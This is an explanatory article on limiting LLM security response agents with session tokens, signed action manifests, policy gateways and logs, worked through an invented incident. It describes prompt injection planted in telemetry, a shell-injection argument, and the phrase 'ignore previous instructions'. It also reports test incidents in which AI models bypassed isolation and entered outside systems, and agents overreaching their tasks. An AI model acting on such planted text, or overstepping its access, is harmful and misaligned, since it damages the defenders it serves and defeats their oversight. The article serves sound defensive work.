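# Limiting what automated security response agents can do: session tokens, signed action manifests and tamper-evident logs

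## What is a response agent, and how can its privileges be misused?

A response agent is software built on a large language model that investigates security alerts and can request or take defensive actions, such as blocking a network address, isolating a computer or disabling a user's account. To act on its own, it needs credentials that few employees hold. It also has to read logs and alerts, and attackers write some of their content. This combination makes the agent itself a security risk. Engineers have proposed ways to limit it, including credentials that last for one incident, signed statements of what the agent may do, and logs in which later changes can be detected.

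### From alerts to automated response

In most large organisations, this work belongs to a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch the networks and respond to attacks. The SOC relies on telemetry, which consists of the logs, alerts and measurements that computers, firewalls and applications produce. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers the telemetry in one place, compares it with rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something looks wrong.

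*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes more security alerts than analysts can work through, the great majority of them false or trivial. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, and its partners, warns of "alert fatigue", in which a team overwhelmed by false alarms misses a real attack or gets to it late.

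The older approach is to script the response using a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform. It applies playbooks, which fix in advance what happens when a given event occurs. Companion guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) gives the example of isolating the source of the event in the network. Scripts can also go wrong, since a badly configured platform can misclassify ordinary user behaviour as an attack and cut off a healthy system. But people write playbooks beforehand, so a reviewer can read one and work out what it will do.

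With a response agent, a model chooses the response at the time of the incident. In the system that Koutidis and colleagues built, the model receives a bundle of related events, a severity score and an excerpt of the original log. It reasons over them in a loop with a time limit, then returns an analysis and a list of proposed actions, which can include blocking an address, killing a process, quarantining or deleting a file, disabling a user, or running a script from a prepared template. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) prints the prompt for a simpler agent, which must choose between blocking an address, deleting a file, killing a process and doing nothing. The prompt includes rules of thumb under which repeated failed logins lead to a block and unclear activity leads to no action. This is fairly close to a playbook, but the model still decides whether the activity counts as malware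 and fills in the name of the target.

### The access each action needs

Microsoft's documentation for its own security products illustrates the powers involved. A program needs the Machine.Isolate permission to isolate a computer, which can then reach only a short list of destinations. To block an address, the program adds it to a list of threat indicators, and the permission Microsoft requires of an unattended application covers reading and writing all indicators. Disabling an account takes two permissions, one to enable and disable accounts and one to read user records, which Microsoft describes as the least privileged combination for the purpose. To disable an administrator's account, the application must also hold a higher administrator role, according to Microsoft's *Update user*.

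These permissions specify kinds of operation without naming a target. A program that needs to isolate one computer receives permission to isolate computers in general, and the interface accepts up to 100 such calls a minute and 1,500 an hour. The account permission lets a program re-enable users as well as disable them. Under the rule of least privilege, a program holds only the access its current task needs. Even the narrowest permission a vendor offers can still be much broader than that, and this difference causes most of the other problems in this subject.

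### An illustrative incident

In this invented example, a finance department workstation, FIN-22, sends short, regular signals to the outside address 203.0.113.7 on port 8888. Such signals can mean that malware on the machine is contacting its operator for instructions. The SIEM platform raises an alert, which goes to a response agent that has permission to isolate computers, block addresses and disable accounts. A sensible response would be to block 203.0.113.7 and perhaps isolate FIN-22 while an analyst examines it.

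The same network contains a monitoring server, MON-01, at the internal address 10.0.5.10, which contacts every workstation at regular intervals to collect telemetry. Nobody should ever block it, because the SOC would lose its view of the network in the middle of an attack. But its traffic with FIN-22 is small, frequent and evenly spaced, like the suspicious traffic.

Privilege misuse means any use of the agent's access for something its owner did not intend. In this incident, it can happen in four ways: an attacker can steer the agent through the telemetry, the agent can choose the wrong target by mistake, the agent can exceed its task in pursuit of its goal, or someone can steal the agent's credential and use it without the agent. The mistake and the overreach need no attacker. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run cloud infrastructure, includes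 such cases in its threat model as "benign failure", alongside planted text and low-ranking insiders.

### Steering the agent through telemetry

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. An attacker can do this without access to the model, by writing something the model will later read. Response agents read a lot of text that attackers write, including the contents of web requests, the user names in failed logins, and file names. Koutidis and colleagues call this input "hostile by construction".

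The malware on FIN-22 could write a log entry stating that 203.0.113.7 is an approved backup service and that the security team has traced the problem to 10.0.5.10. If the agent accepts this, it leaves the attacker's channel open and blocks the monitoring server. Because the entry contains no command, a filter that searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would find nothing in it. An analyst in a hurry might also believe it.

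Developers can mark such text as data and train the model to give it less weight, which lowers the odds of a successful attack, but nothing inside the model enforces the boundary between data and commands. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database carried them out. Parameterised queries solved it by keeping commands and data apart, so that the database can never treat data as commands. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that no equivalent exists for language models. A model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. The essay concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should limit what a misled model can do.

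In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed that adversaries can manipulate telemetry to mislead AI operations agents into compromising the infrastructure they manage. The paper also presents a defence that cleans the telemetry before the agent reads it, which reliably blocked these attacks in the experiments. These agents diagnose and repair faults in IT systems rather than respond to security threats. Security response agents have the same kind of exposure, however, because they also read what *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes as an observation channel that an adversary can write to.

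*Containing the Autonomous Operator* assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every tool the agent uses afterwards and every target it names. Real injections will often achieve less, but the assumption is useful for design because it moves attention from the model's judgement, which nobody can guarantee, to the permissions around it.

### The confused deputy

The attacker who planted the log entry on FIN-22 isn't allowed to block anything on the company's network, so they get the agent to do it with its own permissions. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone gets to use its authority for a person who lacks it.

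*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* illustrates the pattern with an imaginary organisation that puts an AI agent in charge of procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued this guidance in May 2026. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and, with carefully worded requests, gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, neither of which an ordinary user could do. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because they record each action under a trusted agent's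 identity.

The attacker can also be an insider. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee asks a software-update agent to install a patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no authority over the logs, but the agent can write almost anywhere on the file system, so it deletes them. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, classifies this kind of misuse as a form of privilege escalation, in which the attacker uses an agent's privileges to take actions they cannot take directly.

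This kind of privilege misuse is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computer-timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to write its debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler destroyed the records. Every component had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, but no way to specify which to use for each file. Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants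 the right to write to it.

A response agent is in a worse position than that compiler, which at least received the file name as a separate item that a better-designed system could have checked against the user's own rights. A model receives the SOC's instructions and the attacker's text mixed together, which is why David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The essay also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This works well enough for an assistant that reads email from strangers. Applied strictly to a response agent, it would leave the agent with no privileges. The agent's job is to read what attackers leave behind and then act with the SOC's authority, so its designers have to narrow that authority without removing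 it.

The six agencies recommend agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a program that can disconnect the finance department probably does not qualify. Yet in a statement that July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also expected agentic AI to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. The two positions are consistent only if someone can limit the agent's authority enough to make the risk low.

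### Mistakes about the target

A response agent can take an action that helps an attacker even if it has read nothing the attacker wrote. In the FIN-22 incident, the agent searches the logs for evenly spaced connections, finds two addresses that fit, and requests a block on 10.0.5.10. The request looks normal because the action is permitted and the address is valid and appears in the logs.

Koutidis and colleagues observed two kinds of mistake when they gave their agent 54 staged alerts. In one scenario, an attacker had run a malicious program. The agent rightly proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert, so the request did not identify the process. In another, an intruder had logged in with a genuine user's account. The obvious remedy was to disable the account, but the agent proposed four times to block the intruder's address instead, apparently because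 the address was the most prominent item in the log. Blocking the address is defensible, but the intruder can still log in from another one. The agent ran in a mode that required a person to approve every action, and the researchers carried out none of the proposed actions.

### Exceeding the task

An agent can also identify the right target but do more than anyone wanted. Suppose the SOC tells the agent to stop the suspicious signals from FIN-22. The agent blocks 203.0.113.7, but the malware switches to a new address, and then to a third when the agent blocks the second. The agent then isolates every computer in the finance department and disables the account of everyone who has logged in to FIN-22 that month, which stops the signals but also stops payroll.

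AI researchers call this specification gaming, where a system achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. Unlike a mistake about the target, overreach would not be prevented by better evidence, because the agent may already know exactly which machines it is isolating. An agent can also gain powers that nobody assigned to it from logs, which routinely contain passwords and other credentials, as Koutidis and colleagues point out.

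In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during such tests. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes another test, in which Google's Gemini accessed three real organisations.

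These tests used general models, not response agents, on offensive exercises, and OpenAI and Anthropic had left off safeguards that their released products normally have. The tests don't measure how often a response agent would overreach. But they make it unsafe to assume that a capable model will stay within its assignment just because the assignment is narrow. Anthropic's own assessment found a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

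### A stolen credential

Programs identify themselves to one another with secret keys or tokens, and usually anyone who presents a valid token gets the access it grants. A thief who copies the response agent's token therefore does not need to deceive the model. The thief could isolate hundreds of machines, or re-enable an account that the SOC had disabled, from any computer that can reach the interface. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance attributes such thefts to keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect badly. It adds that actions under a stolen identity are hard to detect because monitoring tools treat that identity's behaviour as normal.

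Stolen agent tokens can expose many organisations at once. In August 2025 intruders used access tokens stolen from Salesloft, the company behind Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, to take data from the Salesforce systems of Drift's customers. CyberScoop reported that the thefts ran from at least 8 to 18 August and that Google knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected. On 20 August Salesloft urged customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce, which would invalidate the existing tokens, but according to Krebs on Security (2025) the notice did not mention that the tokens had already been stolen. A response agent's stolen token would also work until it expired or was cancelled, but it would give access to the controls of the network's defences rather than to customer records.

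### Hashes, keyed hashes and signatures

The controls that engineers propose against these four routes rely on three cryptographic techniques, each of which is limited in what it can establish.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. The same message always produces the same hash, and even the smallest change produces a completely different one. With a sound hash function, it is impractical to find two messages that share a hash. If someone changes the address in the order "block 203.0.113.7 for one hour" to 10.0.5.10, the hash no longer matches. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who can replace both the order and its hash can compute a new hash that matches. Checking the hash therefore detects tampering only if the original hash comes from a source the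 attacker cannot reach.

A keyed hash closes that gap by mixing a secret key into the calculation. The standard construction is HMAC (hash-based message authentication code). For a hash function H, a key K and a message m, it computes

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m)).

Here ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and ipad and opad are fixed, public constants. K is first adjusted to the hash function's block length. The formula hashes the message together with one variant of the key, then hashes the result together with another variant. The second hash prevents a known attack on simpler designs, in which an attacker adds text to the end of a message and computes the new hash without the key. Only a holder of K can produce the right value for the altered order. But checking the value requires the same key as producing it, so every component that can verify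 an order can also forge one. If the response agent held K, it could authorise its own requests.

A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The signer keeps a private key, which produces a signature on a particular message, and publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check that signature. If the scheme is sound, the public key gives no practical way to create a new signature. The component that carries out blocks on the network can therefore hold only the public key, and an intruder who breaks into it still cannot sign orders. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but the order may still be unwise. If the SOC's own system signs an order to block 10.0.5.10, the signature will verify and the block will cut off the monitoring server.

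## What happens between the agent's proposal and an action?

The model's recommendation to block 203.0.113.7 is only text. The block takes effect when a program with the right credentials changes a firewall rule. The main way to confine a response agent is to put ordinary software between the recommendation and the rule change. This software applies fixed rules, returns the same decision for the same request, and keeps the powerful credentials away from the model.

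### One request, from alert to log entry

The sequence below follows the FIN-22 incident through a composite design. Koutidis and colleagues built the part that turns a model's proposal into a command, but they do not describe session tokens or signed manifests. Those parts draw on the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which recommends such controls but does not implement them. The table shows one workable way to distribute the keys.

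| Component | What it holds | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint program on FIN-22 | A private key that identifies the machine | Untrusted once malware controls the machine |
| Language model | No keys | Untrusted |
| Agent software around the model | Its own private key and the session token | Untrusted for decisions |
| Policy service | The private key that signs action manifests | Trusted |
| Token service | The private key that signs session tokens | Trusted |
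| Enforcement gateway | The matching public keys, and the credentials for the firewall and other security products | Trusted |
| Log service | The private key that signs log entries | Trusted |

The incident begins when the endpoint program, a small piece of software that collects logs and can carry out commands on FIN-22, sends the SIEM platform a report of the regular connections. In the system that Koutidis and colleagues built, the report travels over mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side proves its identity with a private key. This establishes which machine sent a log line, but the line may still be false, because malware on FIN-22 can write to logs that the endpoint program reads. The researchers assume that the attacker controls at least one such log source and that the SIEM platform's central server, called the manager, remains uncompromised.

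The alert opens a session. The agent software, the ordinary code around the model, gathers the related events and sends them to the model through a proxy, a program that inspects traffic in both directions. The proxy first uses a language model to check whether the text contains an injection attempt. That model's instructions distinguish a log line that only describes an attack, such as a failed password for an administrator account, from one that also contains orders for the reader. After the main model replies, the proxy checks the reply for personal data and infrastructure details, including private network addresses. Taken literally, this second check would block any proposal that names 10.0.5.10, the monitoring server's address. That would protect the server by accident, but the check would also block a proper response against any other internal address. Both checks depend on a language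 model's judgement, so the rest of the design has to work when an attacker gets past them.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification for software that intercepts agents' actions, gives the fullest argument for distrusting the model. The same input can produce different outputs, and nobody can reliably inspect the reasoning behind an action. Code review and testing therefore cannot establish what an agent will do with a new alert, and attackers write part of what it reads. Errico concludes that designers should treat both the model and the agent software around it as potentially compromised. Koutidis and colleagues are a little more lenient. They call the model's provider "semi-trusted", but still forbid sending it unredacted sensitive data or executing the model's output as written. Under Errico's stricter view, an attacker may control the agent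 software too, so any credential that software holds must grant little enough access that its theft would be tolerable.

In the FIN-22 incident, the model proposes to block 203.0.113.7 and gives its reasons. The agent software forwards the proposal to the policy service, which checks whether this session may take this action against this target. The reasons go into the record for an analyst to read later, but the policy service should ignore them because an attacker who has misled the model can influence its reasons too. The policy check is also the first step that can stop a proposal to block the monitoring server, 10.0.5.10, provided that someone has put it on a list of protected addresses.

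The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a central service make this decision again for every request. In their hypothetical example, an organisation connects its customer support agent to another company's scheduling component and grants the component broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent relies on the authorisation it stored earlier, so the attacker can reach account functions that should have required a new check each time. A response agent with a stored approval to "block addresses" would have the same weakness, because an approval given for 203.0.113.7 would still be valid when the agent tried to block 10.0.5.10.

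After the policy service approves the block, the token service issues a short-lived session token that names the operation and the target. This follows the agencies' advice to use just-in-time credentials, which a system creates when a privileged action needs them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management*, version 1.0 of the AARM specification (Errico, 2026), recommends credentials for single actions over credentials for a whole session.

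Each time the agent software uses the token, it also signs a fresh message with its own private key. The agencies recommend a new cryptographic proof of this kind before every privileged call. NIST, the US standards agency, points to an existing protocol, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, that ties a token to the holder of a key and can keep many thefts from succeeding. A thief who has only the token cannot use it, but an intruder who controls the agent software can use both the token and the key, so the token's permissions still have to be narrow.

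The policy service also signs an action manifest, in this case stating that the session may block 203.0.113.7 for one hour. The enforcement gateway checks the signature with the policy service's public key and compares the manifest with the request. If malware has changed the address in the request on the way, they won't match and the gateway will refuse the request. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance recommends signatures on authorised commands, and integrity checks on the definition of the agent's task and its constraints. The integrity checks are needed because an attacker who could rewrite the task from "investigate FIN-22" to "secure the finance department" would not have to alter any individual command.

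The gateway then makes the change with its own credentials. It holds the broad vendor permissions, such as Microsoft's permission to isolate any computer, so the agent never receives them. The permissions are still just as broad, so an intruder inside the gateway could use all of them, and a gateway that forwarded requests without checking them would be a confused deputy. The gateway also has to be the only route to the firewall because, as Errico notes, a gateway does not cover web requests, database connections or shell commands that go around it.

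The gateway can send the block to the network firewall or to the endpoint program on FIN-22. Koutidis and colleagues use the firewall built into each machine's operating system. Malware with administrator rights on FIN-22 could remove a rule from that built-in firewall, but not from a separate network firewall.

Finally, the gateway sends the request, the decision and the result to the log service. The agencies advise keeping agents in environments with no write access to logs, which would have preserved the firewall logs in their example of the software-update agent. The log should also include refused requests, because repeated attempts to block 10.0.5.10 may be the first sign that someone has misled the agent.

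### The closed action list

The policy service and the gateway can check a request reliably only if its meaning is fixed. Shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system, are hard to check reliably because many different commands have the same effect and a harmless-looking command can contain another. Koutidis and colleagues keep the model from writing commands by giving it a closed action list, a fixed set of six actions such as "block IP" and "disable user". The model must choose one and supply an argument, such as an address or a user name.

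Suppose that FIN-22 runs Linux and the model returns "block IP" with the argument 203.0.113.7. The manager confirms that the action is on the list. It then tests the argument against a strict pattern for internet addresses and puts it into a template written for Linux. Windows and macOS have their own templates. The result might look like this:

`iptables -I OUTPUT -j DROP -d 203.0.113.7`

The command makes the machine's own firewall drop outgoing traffic to that address. Before the command runs, another check confirms that the program, here iptables, is on a short list of permitted programs. It also scans the arguments for destructive patterns and for characters with a special meaning in a shell. A match would stop the command and produce a report, but this command passes.

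Suppose planted text has led the model to give the address as `203.0.113.7; systemctl stop rsyslog`. In a shell, a semicolon ends one command and starts the next. If the manager pasted this text into the template and a shell ran it, the machine would block the address and then try to stop its logging service. The manager refuses the request because the argument is not an address. If a carelessly written address pattern let the text through, the later scan should still find the semicolon.

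The closed list separates commands from data, as a parameterised query does, but only in the language model's output. The manager's programmers write every command in advance, and the model can only fill in a blank.

A request to block 10.0.5.10 passes all of these checks because the action is on the list, the address is well formed and the command contains nothing forbidden. An attacker can no longer invent a command, but Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still try to influence which action and target the model chooses. A stricter address pattern would not help because it tests only the form of the argument, so someone has to tell the system that this particular address matters.

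The manager also limits how many actions it takes in each cycle and waits before applying the same rule to the same target again. These limits would slow an agent that had started to disable accounts across the finance department, but they would not protect the monitoring server, which a single action can cut off.

How reliably an argument can be checked depends on its type. An internet address is easy to check because it has a strict format. The format of a process number is just as easy to check, but the operating system reuses these numbers, so a valid one may refer to a different process by the time the command runs. File names are harder to check because Linux allows almost any character in them. An attacker could put a semicolon in the name of a malicious file, and a scan that rejects semicolons would then block the command that would quarantine the file. This prevents a stray command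 from running, but the malware stays where it is until a person deals with the report.

The paper describes the final scan as part of the endpoint program's work, but also lists it among the checks the manager performs before sending a command. A scan on the manager is more trustworthy, because malware with enough control of FIN-22 can alter whatever runs on it.

A closed list also excludes some useful actions. This one has no entry for isolating a computer, so the agent could block 203.0.113.7 but could not ask to disconnect FIN-22. Koutidis and colleagues note that repairs such as installing patches or restoring an earlier configuration would need a longer list or a person's approval. One omission is helpful, though. The list has no entry for re-enabling an account, so an intruder could not use the agent to recover one that the SOC had disabled, even though Microsoft's permission covers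 both disabling and re-enabling.

The sixth action is the exception because it runs a custom script from a template, so its safety depends on what the organisation puts in that template. A script that restarts one named service adds little risk, but one that accepts free text as a command would defeat the purpose of the whole design by letting the agent write its own commands.

### Judging an action in its context

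A closed list limits which actions the agent can take, but it cannot ensure that an action makes sense in a particular incident. Errico's AARM specification tries to add a check for this. It covers AI agents in general, and most of its examples involve email and databases.

An AARM system intercepts each proposed action before it takes effect and describes it as

a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts).

Here t is the tool, op the operation, p its parameters, id the identities behind the request, ctx the session context and ts the time. For the block in the FIN-22 incident, t is the firewall, op is "block", and p contains the address and duration. The identities include the person the agent acts for, the service account, the agent and the session, with the permissions each holds at that moment.

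The session context is a running record of what the agent has done and seen. After the nth action it becomes

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ},

where aₙ is the action, oₙ is its output, and δₙ stands for signals that the system derives from them, such as the sensitivity of the data or whether the agent has moved beyond its expected scope. A policy then maps the action and the context together to a decision. This matters because several acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable one. Isolating one finance computer may be reasonable, and so may isolating the next, but the running record shows when the agent is close to shutting down the whole department.

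The specification sorts the difficult cases into four classes. The examples in the table come from the invented incident.

| Class | How the system treats the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Refuses it whatever the context | Blocking the monitoring server at 10.0.5.10 |
| Context-dependent deny | Normally permits it, but refuses when it does not fit the session | Disabling an account when the session has found no sign of a stolen login |
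| Context-dependent allow | Normally refuses it, but permits it or asks a person when the context supports it | Isolating FIN-22 after an analyst has confirmed malware there |
| Context-dependent defer | Holds it because the context is incomplete or contradictory | Blocking an outside address before a check of its owner has finished |

The policy can return five decisions: "allow", "deny", "modify", "step up" and "defer". "Modify" changes the action's parameters, for example by shortening a permanent block to one hour. "Step up" pauses the action until a person approves it, and "defer" pauses it until more information arrives. The system must defer when a rule needs information that the session does not yet contain, or when two rules of equal priority disagree. If no answer comes within a set time, the system refuses the action by default. The system must also limit the number of waiting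 actions and refuse new ones once it reaches that limit.

The forbidden class is the most useful one for a response agent. A rule that nobody may block 10.0.5.10 works however convincing the planted evidence is, because the system applies the rule regardless of context. But someone has to identify every such target in advance and keep the list current.

The context-dependent classes are less secure in this setting. The specification compares actions with the user's original request, but a response agent often starts from an alert that no person wrote, so the SOC would have to supply a standing statement of the task instead. The session context also includes the results of log searches, which Errico classes as untrusted data. If the malware on FIN-22 plants a log entry that blames 10.0.5.10, the system will judge the block against a context that includes that entry. Errico accepts that the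 specification only partly addresses attackers who alter the agent's surroundings in this way. A cautious SOC could let the context tighten a rule automatically but require a person to approve any loosening.

One optional part of the specification measures how far an action has drifted from the original request. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between the request r₀ and the action aₙ is

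d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ)).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, which gives a distance of 0. Measuring this distance might expose an agent that has gone from stopping a suspicious signal to disabling accounts. It would probably not distinguish a block on 203.0.113.7 from a block on 10.0.5.10, because the two requests differ only in the IP address. The specification sets no universal threshold and leaves each organisation to find one by experiment.

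An AARM system can run in several places, and the places that are harder to bypass give it less context. A network gateway is hard for the agent to avoid if all traffic has to pass through it, but it receives only requests and responses. Code inside the agent software can read the full conversation, but a bug or compromise there can cause the check to be skipped. Monitoring in the operating system's kernel is the hardest to evade, but it can detect only that a program opened a connection, not why, so Errico does not accept it as sufficient on its own. When an outside company runs the agent, the customer depends on that company to call the customer's policy service before each action.

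Conformance also requires that the system have no mode in which actions skip the policy check. An attacker who overloads the policy service can therefore stop a response agent from blocking anything. Errico leaves such attacks to other controls, so the SOC needs a way for analysts to act when the automated route is down.

The February 2026 paper was a specification with no implementation. It defined no message format and left others to measure the delays its checks would add. Products followed quickly. In April the compliance company Vanta, where Errico had developed the idea, handed the specification to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Errico (2026), in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*, counted 42 companies in the project's registry, of which three (Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal) had passed its conformance review. In August Airia (2026), a company that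 sells AI management software, announced that it had also passed and that fewer than ten platforms worldwide had done so. Most registry listings are weak evidence of working controls because, according to AARM's *Builder Registry*, a company can appear as "aligned" without any testing.

In the conformance review, an AI tool interviews the vendor about each requirement and asks for a screenshot or document to support every "yes". Members of the working group then make the final decision. Vendors must also run their systems in production with real agents. The tests in the specification check whether functions work. For example, a tester writes a rule that forbids an action, submits that action, and confirms that it does not run. This is useful evidence that a control exists, but it does not measure how often an attacker gets a harmful action approved or how often the system refuses a legitimate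 one. Neither the specification nor the vendors' announcements give these rates or describe a trial with a security response agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* is still developing the conformance requirements and benchmarks.

### What the agencies' guidance leaves open

The six agencies' recommendations cover most of the sequence from proposal to log entry, and some go further. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving every agent its own identity and keys, keeping a registry of approved agents, and refusing any key not in it. They also recommend that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. In the FIN-22 design, this would help the token service detect replaced agent software. It would not detect prompt injection, because an injected agent still runs the code its owner installed.

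The agencies suggest separating agents into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", where the Actuator carries out actions. One agent could then read the logs from FIN-22, and another that never saw them could submit the block. The separation helps only if the message between them is as restricted as an entry on a closed action list. If the reader passed on a free-text summary, it could include the attacker's false account of 10.0.5.10.

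Another suggestion is to have a second agent check new tasks against policy before they run. This may catch some mistakes, but if the second agent reads the same logs, the same planted entry can mislead it. It is therefore better to use one alongside a policy service with fixed rules than in place of it.

The guidance names mutual TLS for calls between agents and services, but it gives no protocol for signing commands or deciding whether to allow requests. It does not specify what a signed command must contain, who should sign it, how recent a "fresh" proof must be, or what the gateway should do when the policy service does not respond. How much protection an organisation gets depends on these details. One product might sign "this session may block 203.0.113.7 for one hour", while another might sign "this agent may change firewall rules". Both would use cryptographic signatures, as the agencies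 recommend, but the second would also allow the agent to block the monitoring server.

Some of the parts are already available. NIST says organisations can already use tightly scoped tokens, including tokens that only one intended service will accept, although the standards need further development before they fully suit agents. Official advice on how to put the parts together is less advanced. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has a project on the subject, but its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still lists the project as soliciting comments.

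## How can an agent's credentials be limited to one incident?

The gateway holds the vendors' broad permissions, but the agent still needs its own credential to prove that it may request a block. If that credential is a session token, a thief who copies it can use it only for one incident, and usually only for a few minutes. A standing key is easy to set up, but it works for every incident until someone replaces it. A thief who copied one during the FIN-22 investigation could use it months later against any machine the agent can reach.

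Standing keys are still common. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that current agents keep credentials in environment variables and configuration files. Every tool and sub-agent they start inherits those credentials, and any other program running under the same user account can read them. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security audit of nine virtual machines that run AI agents in healthcare found twelve credentials in one machine's start-up file. The audit agent can log in to every machine in the fleet, so its key would probably be the most valuable one to steal.

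Much of the access that programs hold goes unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, which found that users and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held.

### A token for the FIN-22 incident

After the policy service approves the block on 203.0.113.7, the token service could issue a token with these fields:

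| Field | Value | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | soc-responder-1 | Only this registered agent may use the token |
| Session | The FIN-22 investigation | The token ends when the SOC closes the session |
| Permitted operation | Block an address for up to one hour | The agent cannot isolate machines or disable accounts |
| Target | 203.0.113.7 | The gateway will refuse a block on 10.0.5.10 |
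| Expiry | 14:15, fifteen minutes after issue | A copy found later is useless |
| Number of uses | 3 | The agent gets one attempt and two retries |
| Recipient | The enforcement gateway | Other services will reject the token |
| Holder's key | A hash of the agent software's public key | A thief also needs the matching private key |

The token service signs all the fields together, so changing any of them invalidates the signature. The token can also carry a hash of the session's signed action manifest. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes also writing the limits on time and number of uses into the manifest.

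The agent's identity stays the same from one incident to the next. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends a stable identity for each agent, with time limits on the roles, tokens and approvals attached to it. A new identity for every task would make it harder to track an agent's behaviour over time or shut the agent down.

If a token covers more than one action, it has to pair each operation with its own target. Suppose the agent needs to read logs from the monitoring server, MON-01, and isolate FIN-22. A token that listed the two operations and the two targets separately would also let the agent isolate MON-01.

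### What a stolen token is worth

Suppose a thief steals a token with ten minutes left and can send two requests a second. If only the expiry time limits its use, the thief can make

10 × 60 × 2 = 1,200 requests.

A thief with a token that permitted the isolation of any computer could disconnect a large company. Microsoft's limit of 100 isolation calls a minute would still allow 1,000 in ten minutes. A cap of three uses would allow at most three, or fewer if the agent had already used the token. If the token's target field also restricted it to 203.0.113.7, the thief could only block that address, which the SOC wanted to do anyway.

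The gateway needs only a clock to check the expiry time, but it must count uses to enforce the use limit. It must record each use before acting on the request, or two requests that arrive together could both count as the third. Two gateways with separate counts would allow three uses each. The cap also does little against an attacker who steers the agent through planted logs, because the agent can ask the token service for another token. The token service therefore needs to limit how many tokens a session may request.

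The last field holds a hash of the agent software's public key. On each request, the gateway checks the key against this hash and then checks the signature. Without this field, the token would be a bearer token, which works for anyone who finds a copy in an error message, a debugging log or a model's output.

A thief might instead record a complete signed request and send it again. To prevent this, the signature has to cover something that changes each time. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) uses a sequence number that must always increase, a random value that must never repeat, and a timestamp. The signature should also cover the operation and target, or the thief could reuse it for a different request.

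### Cancelling a token early

At 14:05 an analyst might realise that planted log entries have misled the agent and want to cancel its tokens immediately. Whether this works depends on how the gateway checks tokens. If they are signed, the gateway can check them offline by verifying the signature with a public key and reading the expiry time, without contacting the token service. This is fast and works even when the token service is down. But cancelling a token doesn't change its bytes, so a gateway that hasn't been notified of the cancellation will accept the token until it expires at 14:15.

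The alternative is to check every request with the token service. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal to extend a login standard to AI agents, recommends short lifetimes for access tokens and makes this online check optional. With the check, tokens can be cancelled much faster, but every action depends on another service that an attacker could overload, as they could the policy service.

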